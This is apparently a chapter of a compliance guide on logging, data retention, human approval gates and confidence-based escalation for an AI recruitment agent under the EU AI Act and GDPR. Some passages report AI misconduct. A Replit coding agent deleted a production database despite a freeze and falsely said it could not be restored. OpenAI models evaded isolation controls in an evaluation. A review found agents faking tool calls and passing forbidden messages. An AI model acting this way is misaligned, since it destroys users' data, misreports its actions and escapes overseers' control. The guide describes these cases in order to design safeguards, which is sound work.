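Article 18's ten-year retention period applies to documentation, including the technical documentation, the quality management records and the EU declaration of conformity. It does not apply to logs of everyday operation, though people sometimes quote it for them. AESIA's guide lists dated and signed test logs among the contents of the technical documentation, so the provider should keep those for ten years.

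The Act does not specify when the six months start. If they run from each event and an employer rejects a January application in May, the provider could delete the record of the agent's reading of the CV in July, two months after the rejection. Counting from the final hiring decision is safer.

Six months may also be shorter than the time an applicant has to complain. EU equality law leaves the deadlines for discrimination claims to each country, and they vary widely:

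| Rule | Period | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | At least 6 months | Not specified |
| AI Act, documentation | 10 years | The system goes on the market or into service |
| Discrimination claim, Germany | 2 months to claim in writing, then 3 months to sue | The applicant receives the rejection; the written claim |
| Discrimination claim, France | 5 years | The discrimination comes to light |
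| Product liability, time to sue | 3 years | The injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable |
| Product liability, final limit | 10 years, or 25 for injuries that appear late | The product goes on the market or into service |

Germany's General Equal Treatment Act and labour court law have long set the German periods, and the French one comes from the Labour Code. A provider should check the current deadline in every country where its customers hire. Under the German rules, an applicant could sue just before the six months end, and the provider might delete the evidence before the court papers arrive. Under the French rule, the provider could have deleted the logs years before a claim begins.

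### Logs as evidence in product liability claims

The product liability periods come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products.

Each EU member state must first write the directive into its own law. By August 2026, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, and eight others had published bills, according to an updated post by the law firm Covington (2025). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives 9 December as the deadline for all 27 member states.

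Few rejected applicants could use these rules. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that is not used for work. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but the directive does not list discrimination or the loss of a job. The rules matter more for an agent that controls an insulin pump or runs machinery in someone's home.

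For those agents, the rules on evidence give the provider a strong reason to keep good logs. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily understandable form, which may mean explaining thousands of raw events.

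Normally the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The court presumes a defect, however, if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after such an order;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

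The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions but will often need logs to do so.

The outcome is less clear if the manufacturer deleted the log before anyone complained. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a manufacturer could argue that this excludes a log it lawfully deleted. That argument seems reasonable for routine deletion on a published schedule but weak for deletion after an accident. Even if the court accepts it, the manufacturer can't use the deleted log to rebut the other presumptions.

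Logs can also help establish when a defect arose. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if it came from a software update under the manufacturer's control. A record of every version would show whether the defect was present from the start or introduced by an update.

### The limits that data protection sets

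The recruitment agent's logs are full of personal data, so keeping everything for ten years could breach the GDPR, even though it would address most of these concerns. As well as data minimisation, the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need and, in many cases, to erase it on request. Articles 19 and 26 of the Act allow for different retention periods under other laws, data protection law in particular.

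Once the Act's duties apply, the employer can normally refuse to erase an applicant's log during the first six months, because the GDPR makes exceptions to the right to erasure where a legal obligation requires the data or someone needs them for a legal claim. After six months, the employer needs its own reason to keep the log, such as a known deadline for discrimination claims. The chance that the data may be useful one day is not a good enough reason.

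VDE reports a similar approach in the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, where companies keep logs long term only if they need them for regulatory or legal purposes. Anyone who receives a copy must be able to keep it secure and delete it when it is no longer needed. This matters for the employer's exports, because a CV that the provider has erased may still be in one of the employer's spreadsheets.

Deletion must also erase the data itself, because many databases only mark a record as deleted and stop showing it. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) describes how deleted embeddings, the numerical summaries of text that AI systems use for searching, can still be reconstructed in some databases. If the recruitment agent stores embeddings of CVs, the provider has to erase those as well.

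### Erasing data without breaking the chain

Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks it, because the next entry depends on the missing hash. The usual solution is to keep personal content out of the chain:

1. When an application arrives, the software creates a random key for that application.
2. It encrypts the CV, prompts, answers and tool results with the key and stores them separately.
3. In the chain, it stores a hash of the encrypted content, with the time, the type of event, the software versions and a random application number.
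4. When the retention period ends, it deletes the encrypted content, destroys the key and adds an entry recording the deletion.

The chain still verifies because its hashes have not changed. It shows that the agent made a proposal at a certain time but no longer shows what the proposal was. Destroying the key also makes any forgotten backup of the content unreadable, unless someone has a copy of the key. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that clears old content in much this way and records each clearance in the chain.

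In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software calculates each event's key from a key shared by the whole batch. This saves storage, but anyone with the shared key can recalculate an event's key after it has been destroyed, so the event stays readable until the shared key is destroyed too. Separate random keys would avoid this, and for 2,000 applications they would take up only 64 kB a month.

Hashing the encrypted content, rather than the original data, prevents someone from recovering the data by hashing guesses. If the software hashed an applicant's unencrypted date of birth, someone could hash all of the roughly 29,000 dates in the past 80 years and find the match almost instantly.

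Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR remains unsettled. *Ghost Vectors* argues that it can, and cites EU data protection guidance that erasure must be verifiable and irreversible. *Agent Flight Recorder* says the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026), which also deletes content and keeps the hash, leaves the legal question open.

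The main difficulty is that the remaining data can still be linked to a person. If the employer's database still connects application A-1187 to a name, for example, the chain shows when the agent assessed that person and when a recruiter decided. The provider should therefore treat those entries as personal data and eventually delete them too. To make this possible, it can start a new chain each month, using the previous month's final hash as the starting value. It can then delete a whole month's entries, keep only that month's final hash, and still verify the months that follow.

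### A retention schedule for the recruitment agent

The following schedule assumes that the employer hires only in Germany, where an applicant has about five months to sue after a rejection. It adds three months for the court papers to arrive and for someone to stop the deletion.

| Material | Keep until | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| CVs, prompts, model answers, tool results, and recruiters' decisions and reasons | 8 months after the final hiring decision | Delete the content and destroy the application's key |
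| Chain entries without that content | The next yearly audit after the content has gone | Delete the whole month |
| Everything about a case under complaint, investigation or court proceedings | The matter ends and a named person authorises deletion | Return to the normal schedule |
| Versions of prompts, tools and settings, and test logs | 10 years after the agent went on the market | Delete with the technical documentation |
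| Monthly totals, such as rejection rates by age group | The provider stops supporting the agent | Delete; leave out groups small enough to identify someone |
| Checkpoints and a list of completed deletions, without names | 10 years after the agent went on the market | Delete |

Article 18 does not clearly require the provider to keep every version of a prompt for ten years. But the versions should contain no applicant data, and they take up little space. Without them, the provider could not explain what an old version of the agent did.

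The first row needs a different period in France. The employer needs some records to answer a late claim, but keeping every prompt and tool result for five years would be hard to defend under the GDPR. A reasonable compromise is to delete most of the content after eight months and keep a small file for each rejection, with the CV the agent used, the job criteria, the proposal and the recruiter's reasons. Only the legal department should have access to these files. The employer should consult its data protection officer, since even these small files would cover 1,400 people a month if recruiters approve every proposed rejection.

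The employer and the provider must be able to stop a deletion in time when an applicant complains. AESIA advises against destroying records involved in legal proceedings without authorisation. If an applicant complains to the employer in the seventh month, the employer has to tell the provider before the eighth month ends, and the provider needs a way to exempt that application's key from deletion. They should rehearse this with an invented applicant before the first real deletion, and check afterwards that the other keys from that month have been deleted.

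## Building approval gates for actions that need a human decision

A log can help an applicant prove that the recruitment agent rejected her unfairly, but it can't stop the rejection. To stop it, the provider needs an approval gate, which blocks an action until an authorised person decides. Article 14 requires proportionate oversight, not approval of every action, so the provider has to choose which actions to gate and be able to justify the choice.

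Requiring approval for every action would probably make oversight worse. If a recruiter spent 30 seconds on each of the agent's 60,000 monthly events, the reviews would take 500 hours a month, mostly on trivial steps such as opening a job description. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* adds that an approval covers only the action shown to the reviewer. The run may already have gone wrong, or someone may have manipulated the agent into reaching the gate through a series of harmless-looking steps.

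### Sorting the agent's actions

The provider can sort actions into classes by how much harm they could do, whether they are reversible, how many people they affect and how much time there is to intervene. It can then match each class to a kind of oversight.

The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. These names come from the contents list of the CEN-CENELEC draft, which DIN published in August 2026. Only the full draft has the detailed requirements, but the ordinary meanings of these names are enough to plan with. A person checks the agent's work afterwards, responds when the software raises an alert, or watches while the agent runs.

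Prior approval has no heading of its own. It fits best under alert-triggered intervention, because the proposed action triggers a request to a person and the software holds the action until that person answers. Only the heading on remote biometric identification plainly describes a block, requiring the software to prevent the use of unreviewed results. A provider that relies on approval gates should check how the final standard classifies them.

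The draft also has a clause on the "reaction timeframe". A person can prevent harm only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

where *t*(harm) is the time until the harm is done. Suppose a recruiter looks at alerts every two hours and needs six minutes to decide. An alert cannot stop an email that leaves immediately, but it can stop one that waits in an outbox for four hours. Adding a delay is often the cheapest way to make an action reversible.

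For the recruitment agent, the classes could look like this. The live interview is an extra function that the agent might gain later:

| Action | Possible harm | Can someone undo it? | People affected | Time to intervene | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort CVs into folders | Low | Yes | One | Days | Retrospective review of a sample |
| Invite an applicant to an interview | Low | Yes, with an apology | One | Days | Retrospective review |
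| Propose far more rejections than usual | High | Yes, until the emails go out | Hundreds | Hours | Alert-triggered intervention |
| Hold a live video interview | Medium | No | One | Seconds | Continuous monitoring |
| Reject an applicant | High | Rarely | One each time, up to 1,400 a month | Days | Alert-triggered intervention, with prior approval |
| Delete applications | High | Only from a backup | Up to 2,000 | Days | Alert-triggered intervention, with prior approval |

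Prior approval works best for actions that are harmful and hard to undo but can wait. An applicant who has waited three weeks loses little if a recruiter takes another day. When an action can't wait, the delay from a gate may itself cause harm. The draft has a separate clause for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. In those cases, the provider can limit what the agent can do or not give it the task.

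The number of people affected can move an action into a different class. One mistaken interview invitation is a nuisance, but 600 invitations for the same half-hour would need someone's attention that morning. The provider can allow single invitations without approval and set an alert for more than, say, 20 an hour.

The provider should build the most important gates into the software instead of telling the employer to check emails before they go out. Article 14 permits both kinds of measure, but VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) advises that providers must build in constraints the system cannot override. The draft standard also sets conditions for leaving a measure to the deployer and has a clause on limits to the remaining risk.

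### Gates that data protection law requires

The law leaves the provider no choice about some gates. The AI Act requires a two-person check for biometric identification, and the GDPR probably requires a gate for the recruitment agent. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to avoid decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example, so the agent's 1,400 rejections would almost certainly qualify if it sent them without a recruiter's involvement.

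The agent's confidence makes no difference, because Article 22 of the GDPR has no exception for accurate systems. An employer also can't review only the cases where applicants object. The EU Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

There are three exceptions. The decision may be necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards may authorise it, or the person may have given explicit consent. None fits the recruitment agent well:

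- Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need automated sifting. An employer that could review every proposed rejection with one additional recruiter would struggle to show the same need.
- A general permission to recruit staff does not authorise automated rejections. The employer would need a specific law with its own safeguards.
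- An applicant who fears that refusing consent will cost her the job has not consented freely.

Even where the first or third exception applies, the employer must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, which CVs often reveal.

Reviewing 1,400 proposed rejections a month at six minutes each takes 140 hours. Over 20 working days, that is 70 cases and seven hours a day, almost a full-time job for one recruiter. The employer has to include this in the cost of the agent. If it budgets for only 35 hours, each case gets 90 seconds, which is hardly enough to read a CV.

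The workload can also peak above the average. If 300 proposals arrive the day after a vacancy closes, they need 30 hours of review, or more than four days for one recruiter. The draft standard has a clause on overload. The sensible response here is to let the queue grow, show its length to a manager and bring in a second reviewer. Shortening each review would remove much of its value, because tired or hurried reviewers tend to approve too readily.

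### When an approval is only a formality

A recruiter clicking "approve" may not be enough. In the case before the EU Court of Justice, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her a score and a broad outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

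The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a "determining role", the CJEU held that calculating it was itself an automated decision, even though another company dealt with the loan application. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation. A 2023 commentary published on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog stresses that the outcome depended on the German court's finding about how banks used the score.

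A court could apply the same reasoning to the recruitment agent and find that its proposals determine the outcome if recruiters approve 1,390 of 1,400. The employer could reply that a separate company produced the score in the SCHUFA case, and that the Court was worried about a gap in protection because the bank usually couldn't explain that score. An employer that uses the agent for its own decisions answers directly to applicants, so the gap is smaller. The Court has not said how far its reasoning extends to such cases.

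A high approval rate doesn't prove that the review is a formality either, since careful reviewers would agree 99% of the time with an agent that was right 99% of the time. The criteria in the 2018 guidelines are whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An employer that wants to rely on human review should therefore be able to show that recruiters open the CVs, spend a plausible amount of time on them and sometimes reject a proposal for reasons of their own.

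The gate must also cover every step that can eliminate an applicant, not only the rejection email. Suppose the agent ranks applicants and recruiters read only the top 50. The agent has in effect rejected everyone else, even if a recruiter later approves the rejection emails. Either someone has to review the lower-ranked applications or the employer needs one of the exceptions.

Article 22 could still change. The Commission proposed amending it in a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on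 Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed their position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament can begin only when Parliament has agreed its own. The present wording applies until the institutions agree.

### Why an instruction is not a gate

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. By his public account, he had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly told him that nobody could restore the data.

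Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Lemkin's rule was only text that the model read, and the agent's account could still delete the database. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* explains that a prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but does not stop it if the model proposes it anyway. The agent was also wrong about whether the deletion was reversible, so a provider should not let the model classify its own actions. Instead, the provider should keep a fixed list of actions that need approval, and deleting records should be on it.

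### How a gate works, step by step

For the recruitment agent, a gate could work like this:

1. The agent proposes an action as a structured request that names the tool and every argument, such as the email template, the applicant's address and the application number. Nothing happens yet.
2. A policy check outside the model classifies the request. It lets the action through, pauses the run to ask a person, or blocks the action and ends the run.
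3. If a person must decide, the software saves the run to permanent storage, including the pending request and all the versions in use, and pauses.
4. The reviewer sees the exact email and recipient, the original CV, the job criteria, the agent's reasons and any warnings from earlier steps.
5. The reviewer approves, changes or refuses the action. The software attaches the decision to that one request and gives it an expiry time, for example 24 hours.
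6. Before it sends the email, the software checks that the approval is valid, unused and unexpired, and that nothing relevant has changed. The run then resumes. If a check fails, the software asks for a new decision or ends the run with the application still open.

To attach the decision to the request, the software can calculate a hash:

*h* = *H*(run ‖ tool ‖ arguments ‖ evidence)

The approval is valid only for this value of *h*. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the hash no longer matches. It also stops matching if the applicant uploads a corrected CV while her case is in the queue, provided the software includes the latest CV when it recalculates the hash.

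The provider must also decide what happens when the policy check fails. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that blocking the action is the only acceptable default where the law requires guarantees, and that a timeout should block it too. This suits recruitment, where an outage delays some emails. It may not suit an agent that adjusts a patient's medication, since stopping could be as dangerous as continuing. The safe response there might be to keep the last approved dose and call a nurse.

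Approval gates are possible only if the software can intercept an action before it happens. Some hosted agents let customers see the logs but not intervene, so customers can detect violations but not prevent them. An employer should check for this limitation before buying an agent.

### How agent frameworks handle the pause

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that handles model calls and tools. Most frameworks provide a way to pause for approval, but they put it in different places. The details change between versions, so a provider should test the version it uses.

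LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain, lets the developer place an interrupt inside any step of the workflow. The framework saves the state and can wait days for a person to answer. It then reruns the interrupted step from the beginning. If that step sends an email before the interrupt, the applicant gets the email twice, the first time before anyone has approved it.

OpenAI's Agents SDK attaches the gate to the tool. The developer marks the email tool as needing approval, and when the agent calls it, the run stops and returns a list of pending calls. The developer can save the run, approve or reject each call, and continue later. The developer can also approve a tool for the rest of the run, which is convenient for reading files but would be a mistake for rejection emails.

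Anthropic's agent software uses hooks, small programs that run at set points and can block a class of tool call before it happens. *Agentic process evidence* compares them with Dogwood, an Amazon tool that checks the arguments of a call at the boundary between agent and tool. The paper counts both as real controls but notes that they sit inside the harness. If a session never loaded the rule, the finished work would not show that it was missing.

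The provider has to add its own controls for who may approve an action, what the reviewer sees and when an approval expires, because none of these pauses includes them. Outside products can help. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes one from Kyvvu, a company that employs two of the paper's three authors. The product works with LangGraph and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, but the paper reports no test results.

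In Kyvvu's system, the agent calls the policy check before each step. The paper warns that a check offers no guarantee if the agent can skip it. A buyer can test any such product by making a tool call, such as sending an email, that bypasses the check. If the email goes out, the product doesn't enforce the check.

### Rules that depend on the whole run

Some actions are risky only because of what came before them. Reading a CV is harmless, and so is sending an email, but an agent that reads one applicant's CV and then emails it to another applicant has leaked personal data. Ordinary access control cannot prevent this, because the agent needs permission for both actions.

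*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore writes each rule as a function of the whole run so far:

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent with its registered details, *P* is the list of steps it has completed, *s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is information shared across runs and agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Most practical rules return only 0 or 1. Access control is the simplest case because it depends only on *A* and the type of action in *s*.

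For the recruitment agent, useful rules of this kind would return 1, and so stop the action, if:

- *s* proposes a rejection and *P* contains an incomplete reading of the applicant's CV;
- *s* sends a rejection and *P* contains no approval with a matching hash;
- *s* sends an email to one applicant and *P* shows that the agent has opened another applicant's file;
- *s* sends a rejection and Σ shows that the employer has already sent more today than its recruiters could have reviewed.

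The first rule would have caught the case of the applicant with eight years of experience whose CV the agent had only half read. The second is stricter than the paper's example, which requires only that a human approval appear somewhere earlier in the run. Under that version, a recruiter's approval of a request for a missing certificate would also have allowed a later rejection email.

These rules don't have to slow the agent down much. The software can keep a short summary of the run, such as whether a reading failed and which files the agent has opened, and update it as the run continues instead of rereading the whole run at each step.

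The paper also combines the rules into one score for each proposed action:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The combined score is meant to be the probability that the action breaks at least one rule. But if ten rules each return 0.1, the score is about 0.65, high enough to stop many useful actions. The calculation is correct only if the rules are independent, which they aren't if all ten react to the same word in an email. The paper acknowledges that rules can interact this way and that Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings not yet checked against real violations. For a legally required gate, yes-or-no rules are safer. Graded scores are more useful for deciding which completed runs to review first.

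A new rule can also block far more than its designer expected. The paper recommends starting in a mode that only flags violations, then comparing the flags with a representative sample of runs before letting the rule block anything.

An agent that works around the rules is a harder problem. The paper, written in March 2026, described the assumption that current agents do not plan their way past such checks as reasonable but fragile. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. *Agentic process evidence* cites an independent review that found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they were not supposed to share. The review also found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

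A recruitment agent has far less reason or opportunity to attack anything, but the provider should still put the final check where the agent cannot avoid it. If the email gateway blocks any rejection email that lacks a valid approval, the check works however the agent reached the gateway.

### What an approval record should contain

*Agentic process evidence* proposes a signed record for each completed piece of agent work. It lists an accountable owner, the human reviewers, the policies and other documents the agent received, and the result. Hashes identify the exact version of each log. The owner is mandatory but reviewers are optional, so an owner's name doesn't show that anyone looked at the work. In one of the paper's examples, a developer is both owner and reviewer of the same change. That may be acceptable for a small software fix, but when a recruiter approves a rejection, the record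 should name the person who read the case.

The paper's record covers a whole process and comes at its end. An approval needs its own record at the moment of decision. For the recruitment agent, it could contain:

| Field | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Run and request identifiers | Which proposal the decision belongs to |
| Exact tool and arguments, with their hash | Whether the approved action is the one that happened |
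| Rule that triggered the gate, with its version | Why the software asked for a decision |
| Documents and warnings on the screen, with their hashes | What the reviewer could have known |
| Reviewer, and the role that gives authority | Whether this person was allowed to decide |
| Accountable owner | Who answers for the process |
| Times at which the case opened and the decision came | Whether there was time to read the evidence |
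| Decision and the reviewer's own reason | Whether the reviewer made a judgement |
| Expiry time, and the time of use | Whether the approval was still valid, and used only once |
| The tool's response | Whether the action succeeded |

The time fields need careful interpretation. A case that stayed open for 40 minutes may have been read carefully or left open over lunch, but four seconds suggests that the recruiter barely read it. Recruiters should also know that the record includes these times, since it contains data about their work as well as about applicants.

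Refusals and expired requests need records too. Without them, the employer can't calculate how often recruiters disagree with the agent, and nobody can tell whether the agent repeated a refused request until someone approved it.

### Stopping and reversing

The contents list of prEN 18229-3 separates four things a reviewer must be able to do: disregard an output, override it, reverse it, and bring the system to a safe state. A recruiter disregards the recruitment agent's proposal by judging the CV herself, and overrides it by changing "reject" to "advance". Both are easy while the email is waiting at the gate.

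Reversing a rejection that has gone out is much harder. The recruiter has to restore the application's status, write to the applicant and hope she is still interested. Once someone else has the job, reversal may be impossible. The employer can make a successful reversal more likely by reviewing complaints quickly and waiting a few days after the rejections go out before filling a vacancy. The provider should state in the instructions which actions can be reversed, how, and for how long.

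A stop button can cause damage of its own if it halts the agent halfway through a task. Suppose a rejection involves changing the applicant's status, cancelling her interview and sending an email. If someone presses stop after the second step, she has lost her interview and nobody has told her. Several precautions help:

- Put the step that nobody can undo last, so that an interrupted task is still reversible.
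- For every earlier step, write down the action that undoes it, such as rebooking the interview, and have the software run it after a stop.
- Give each email a unique number and have the gateway refuse a second email with the same number, so that a restart cannot send it twice.
- List all unfinished applications after a stop and assign them to a person.

The stop must also reach everything the agent has started. Halting the agent will not recall 200 emails already in the email service's queue, and a sub-agent may keep working after the main agent has stopped. The surest method is to withdraw the agent's access to its tools at the gateway, then clear the queue.

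### How gates fail

A gate can exist and still not control anything. The following failures leave signs that an auditor can look for in the records:

| Failure | Example | Sign in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves a summary that differs from the action | The screen shows "send update to applicant", but the email is a rejection | The approval contains the agent's description and no hash of the arguments | Build the screen from the request itself |
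| The agent splits one large action into small ones | Batches of more than 50 emails need a manager's approval, so the agent sends 1,400 in 28 batches of 50 | Many actions at or just below a limit | Count all emails for a vacancy, across runs |
| A timeout counts as a yes | The software sends any rejection that nobody has answered after 24 hours | Approvals without a reviewer, all exactly 24 hours after the request | Let unanswered requests expire as refusals and alert a manager |
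| A check that did not run counts as passed | The policy check crashes and the agent continues | Actions without a policy result | Treat a missing result as a block |
| Someone reuses an old approval | One approval releases two emails | The same approval identifier on two actions | Cancel each approval after its first use |
| A stop leaves work half done | An interview is cancelled but no email follows | Runs that end between linked steps | Undo the earlier steps and assign the case to a person |

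An agent may split a batch without intending to deceive anyone. If it receives an error for a batch of 1,400 emails, it may try smaller batches until one succeeds, as many programs do. Whether a limit works therefore depends on what the software counts.

The missing check is easy to overlook because some common tools behave this way by design. *Agentic process evidence* notes that GitHub, a platform where developers store and review code, counts a required check as satisfied if it reports "skipped" or "neutral". A provider that uses such a check as a gate has to make it report a failure whenever the evidence is missing.

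The provider can trigger each of these failures in a test environment before release. It can change one letter of an email address after the approval, leave a request unanswered overnight, switch off the policy check, and press stop between every pair of linked steps. In each case, the test passes only if no rejection goes out and a named person receives the unfinished application.

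## Escalating to a human when the agent is uncertain

An approval gate stops the same kinds of action every time, however confident the agent is. That suits the recruitment agent's 1,400 proposed rejections, all of which a recruiter has to decide. It suits the other 600 applications less well. The agent invites those applicants to an interview without prior approval, and most of the invitations are probably fine. If the software could identify the doubtful ones, it could escalate them to a recruiter and let the rest go out.

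### From the reject option to learning to defer

Researchers call this selective prediction because the system either answers or abstains. C. K. Chow studied the same problem in 1970, when he worked out when a pattern-recognition program should refuse to classify an input. If every error carries one fixed penalty and every refusal another, the best rule is to refuse whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a fixed threshold.

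*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) notes that Chow's rule is the special case in which whoever takes over is always right. Human experts make mistakes, and work on "learning to defer" drops that assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train a predictor that can hand cases over to an expert, using samples of that expert's decisions. The system learns to hand over the cases where that expert does better than the model, which are not always the hardest ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the deferral rule to experts whose reliability changes over time, such as a recruiter who reads carefully in the morning but skims by five o'clock.

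Most of this theory concerns one prediction at a time, while an agent makes many in a row. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) surveys 120 papers and finds almost none on agents from before 2024. It also points out that different kinds of uncertainty need different responses. The agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, search when a fact is missing, and check again when a tool result is contradictory. A recruiter is therefore not always the right person to ask. If half of a CV is unreadable, the agent should ask the applicant, because the recruiter can only guess what it says.

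### Where a confidence score can come from

There are five main signals. The costs below are for one application, which normally takes 12 model calls:

| Signal | How the software gets it | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads how likely the model found each word fragment it wrote | Almost none | Suppliers often withhold them, and they measure wording as well as meaning |
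| Stated confidence | Asks the model how likely it is to be right | One short answer | Usually too high |
| Agreement | Repeats the run and compares the results | 36 calls for three repeats | Misses errors that happen every time |
| A second model as judge | Asks another model to assess the run | One or more calls | May make the same mistakes |
| Outside data | Compares the agent's work with an independent record | Depends on the record | Covers only what someone else has recorded |

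*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) measured how well token probabilities, self-assessment and agreement among repeated runs separated an agent's successful runs from its failed ones. The tests covered agents built on five models and four sets of simulated tasks, such as airline and retail customer service. Agreement was often the best signal. Among the signals that take little computation, self-assessment was the strongest in most settings. The usefulness of token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the values from different steps. No signal was reliable for every model and task.

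Token probabilities may not be available. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models through online services, none of which returned usable token probabilities.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's stated confidence is better for ranking cases than for estimating probabilities, and suggests that this is because an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. In Lin and colleagues' own experiments, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

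Having a second model judge an agent's work is more effective if the prompt asks it to find faults. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Using a judge from another company may not add much independence. Before starting work, the three models in that study made the same forecast of success or failure for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

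Outside data can reveal errors that every model would make. If the text extractor drops two pages of a CV each time, three repeated runs will give the same wrong answer, and a judge that reads the same text may accept it. Comparing the pages in the file with the pages extracted would catch the error. However, Bouchard and Chauhan cite a 2026 study in which tools that gather evidence made agents more overconfident, while tools that verify results helped to correct this. Agents can also rely on their tools too much. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents rarely declined a specialist model's help even when they would have done better without it.

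The recruitment agent could sensibly escalate as soon as a check against outside data fails, and otherwise use agreement or stated confidence to decide whether to escalate.

### How well calibrated recent models are

A score is calibrated if the agent is right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% confident, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

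*E* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |*a*ₖ − *s*ₖ|

Here *n* is the number of answers, *n*ₖ is the number in band *k*, *a*ₖ is the share of those answers that are right, and *s*ₖ is their average stated confidence. Zero is perfect, and 0.10 means an average gap of ten percentage points.

Three studies from 2026 compared models' stated confidence with their results in quite different settings. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, under a preregistered plan. Kaddour and colleagues had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each solution was to work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. The figures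 from that study cover only answers with at least 90% stated confidence, in the version where irrelevant files surrounded the evidence.

| Study | Model | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 11 models together | 88% | 79% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
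| Sánchez | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 81% |
| Sánchez | Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 89% |

The gaps are largest for the programming agents, but the programming tasks were also the hardest, and overconfidence grows with difficulty. The result therefore doesn't show that agents are worse at judging themselves than chatbots are.

A confidence threshold copied from one product to another can produce very different error rates if the products use different models. Across 15 text-labelling tasks in Ibrahim and Zaki's study, the median calibration error ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. If each model had acted alone whenever it stated at least 90% confidence, then on the median task Opus 5 would have handled 26% of the items alone and got 86% of those right, while Luna would have handled 86% alone and got 64% of those right.

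### Unfamiliar cases

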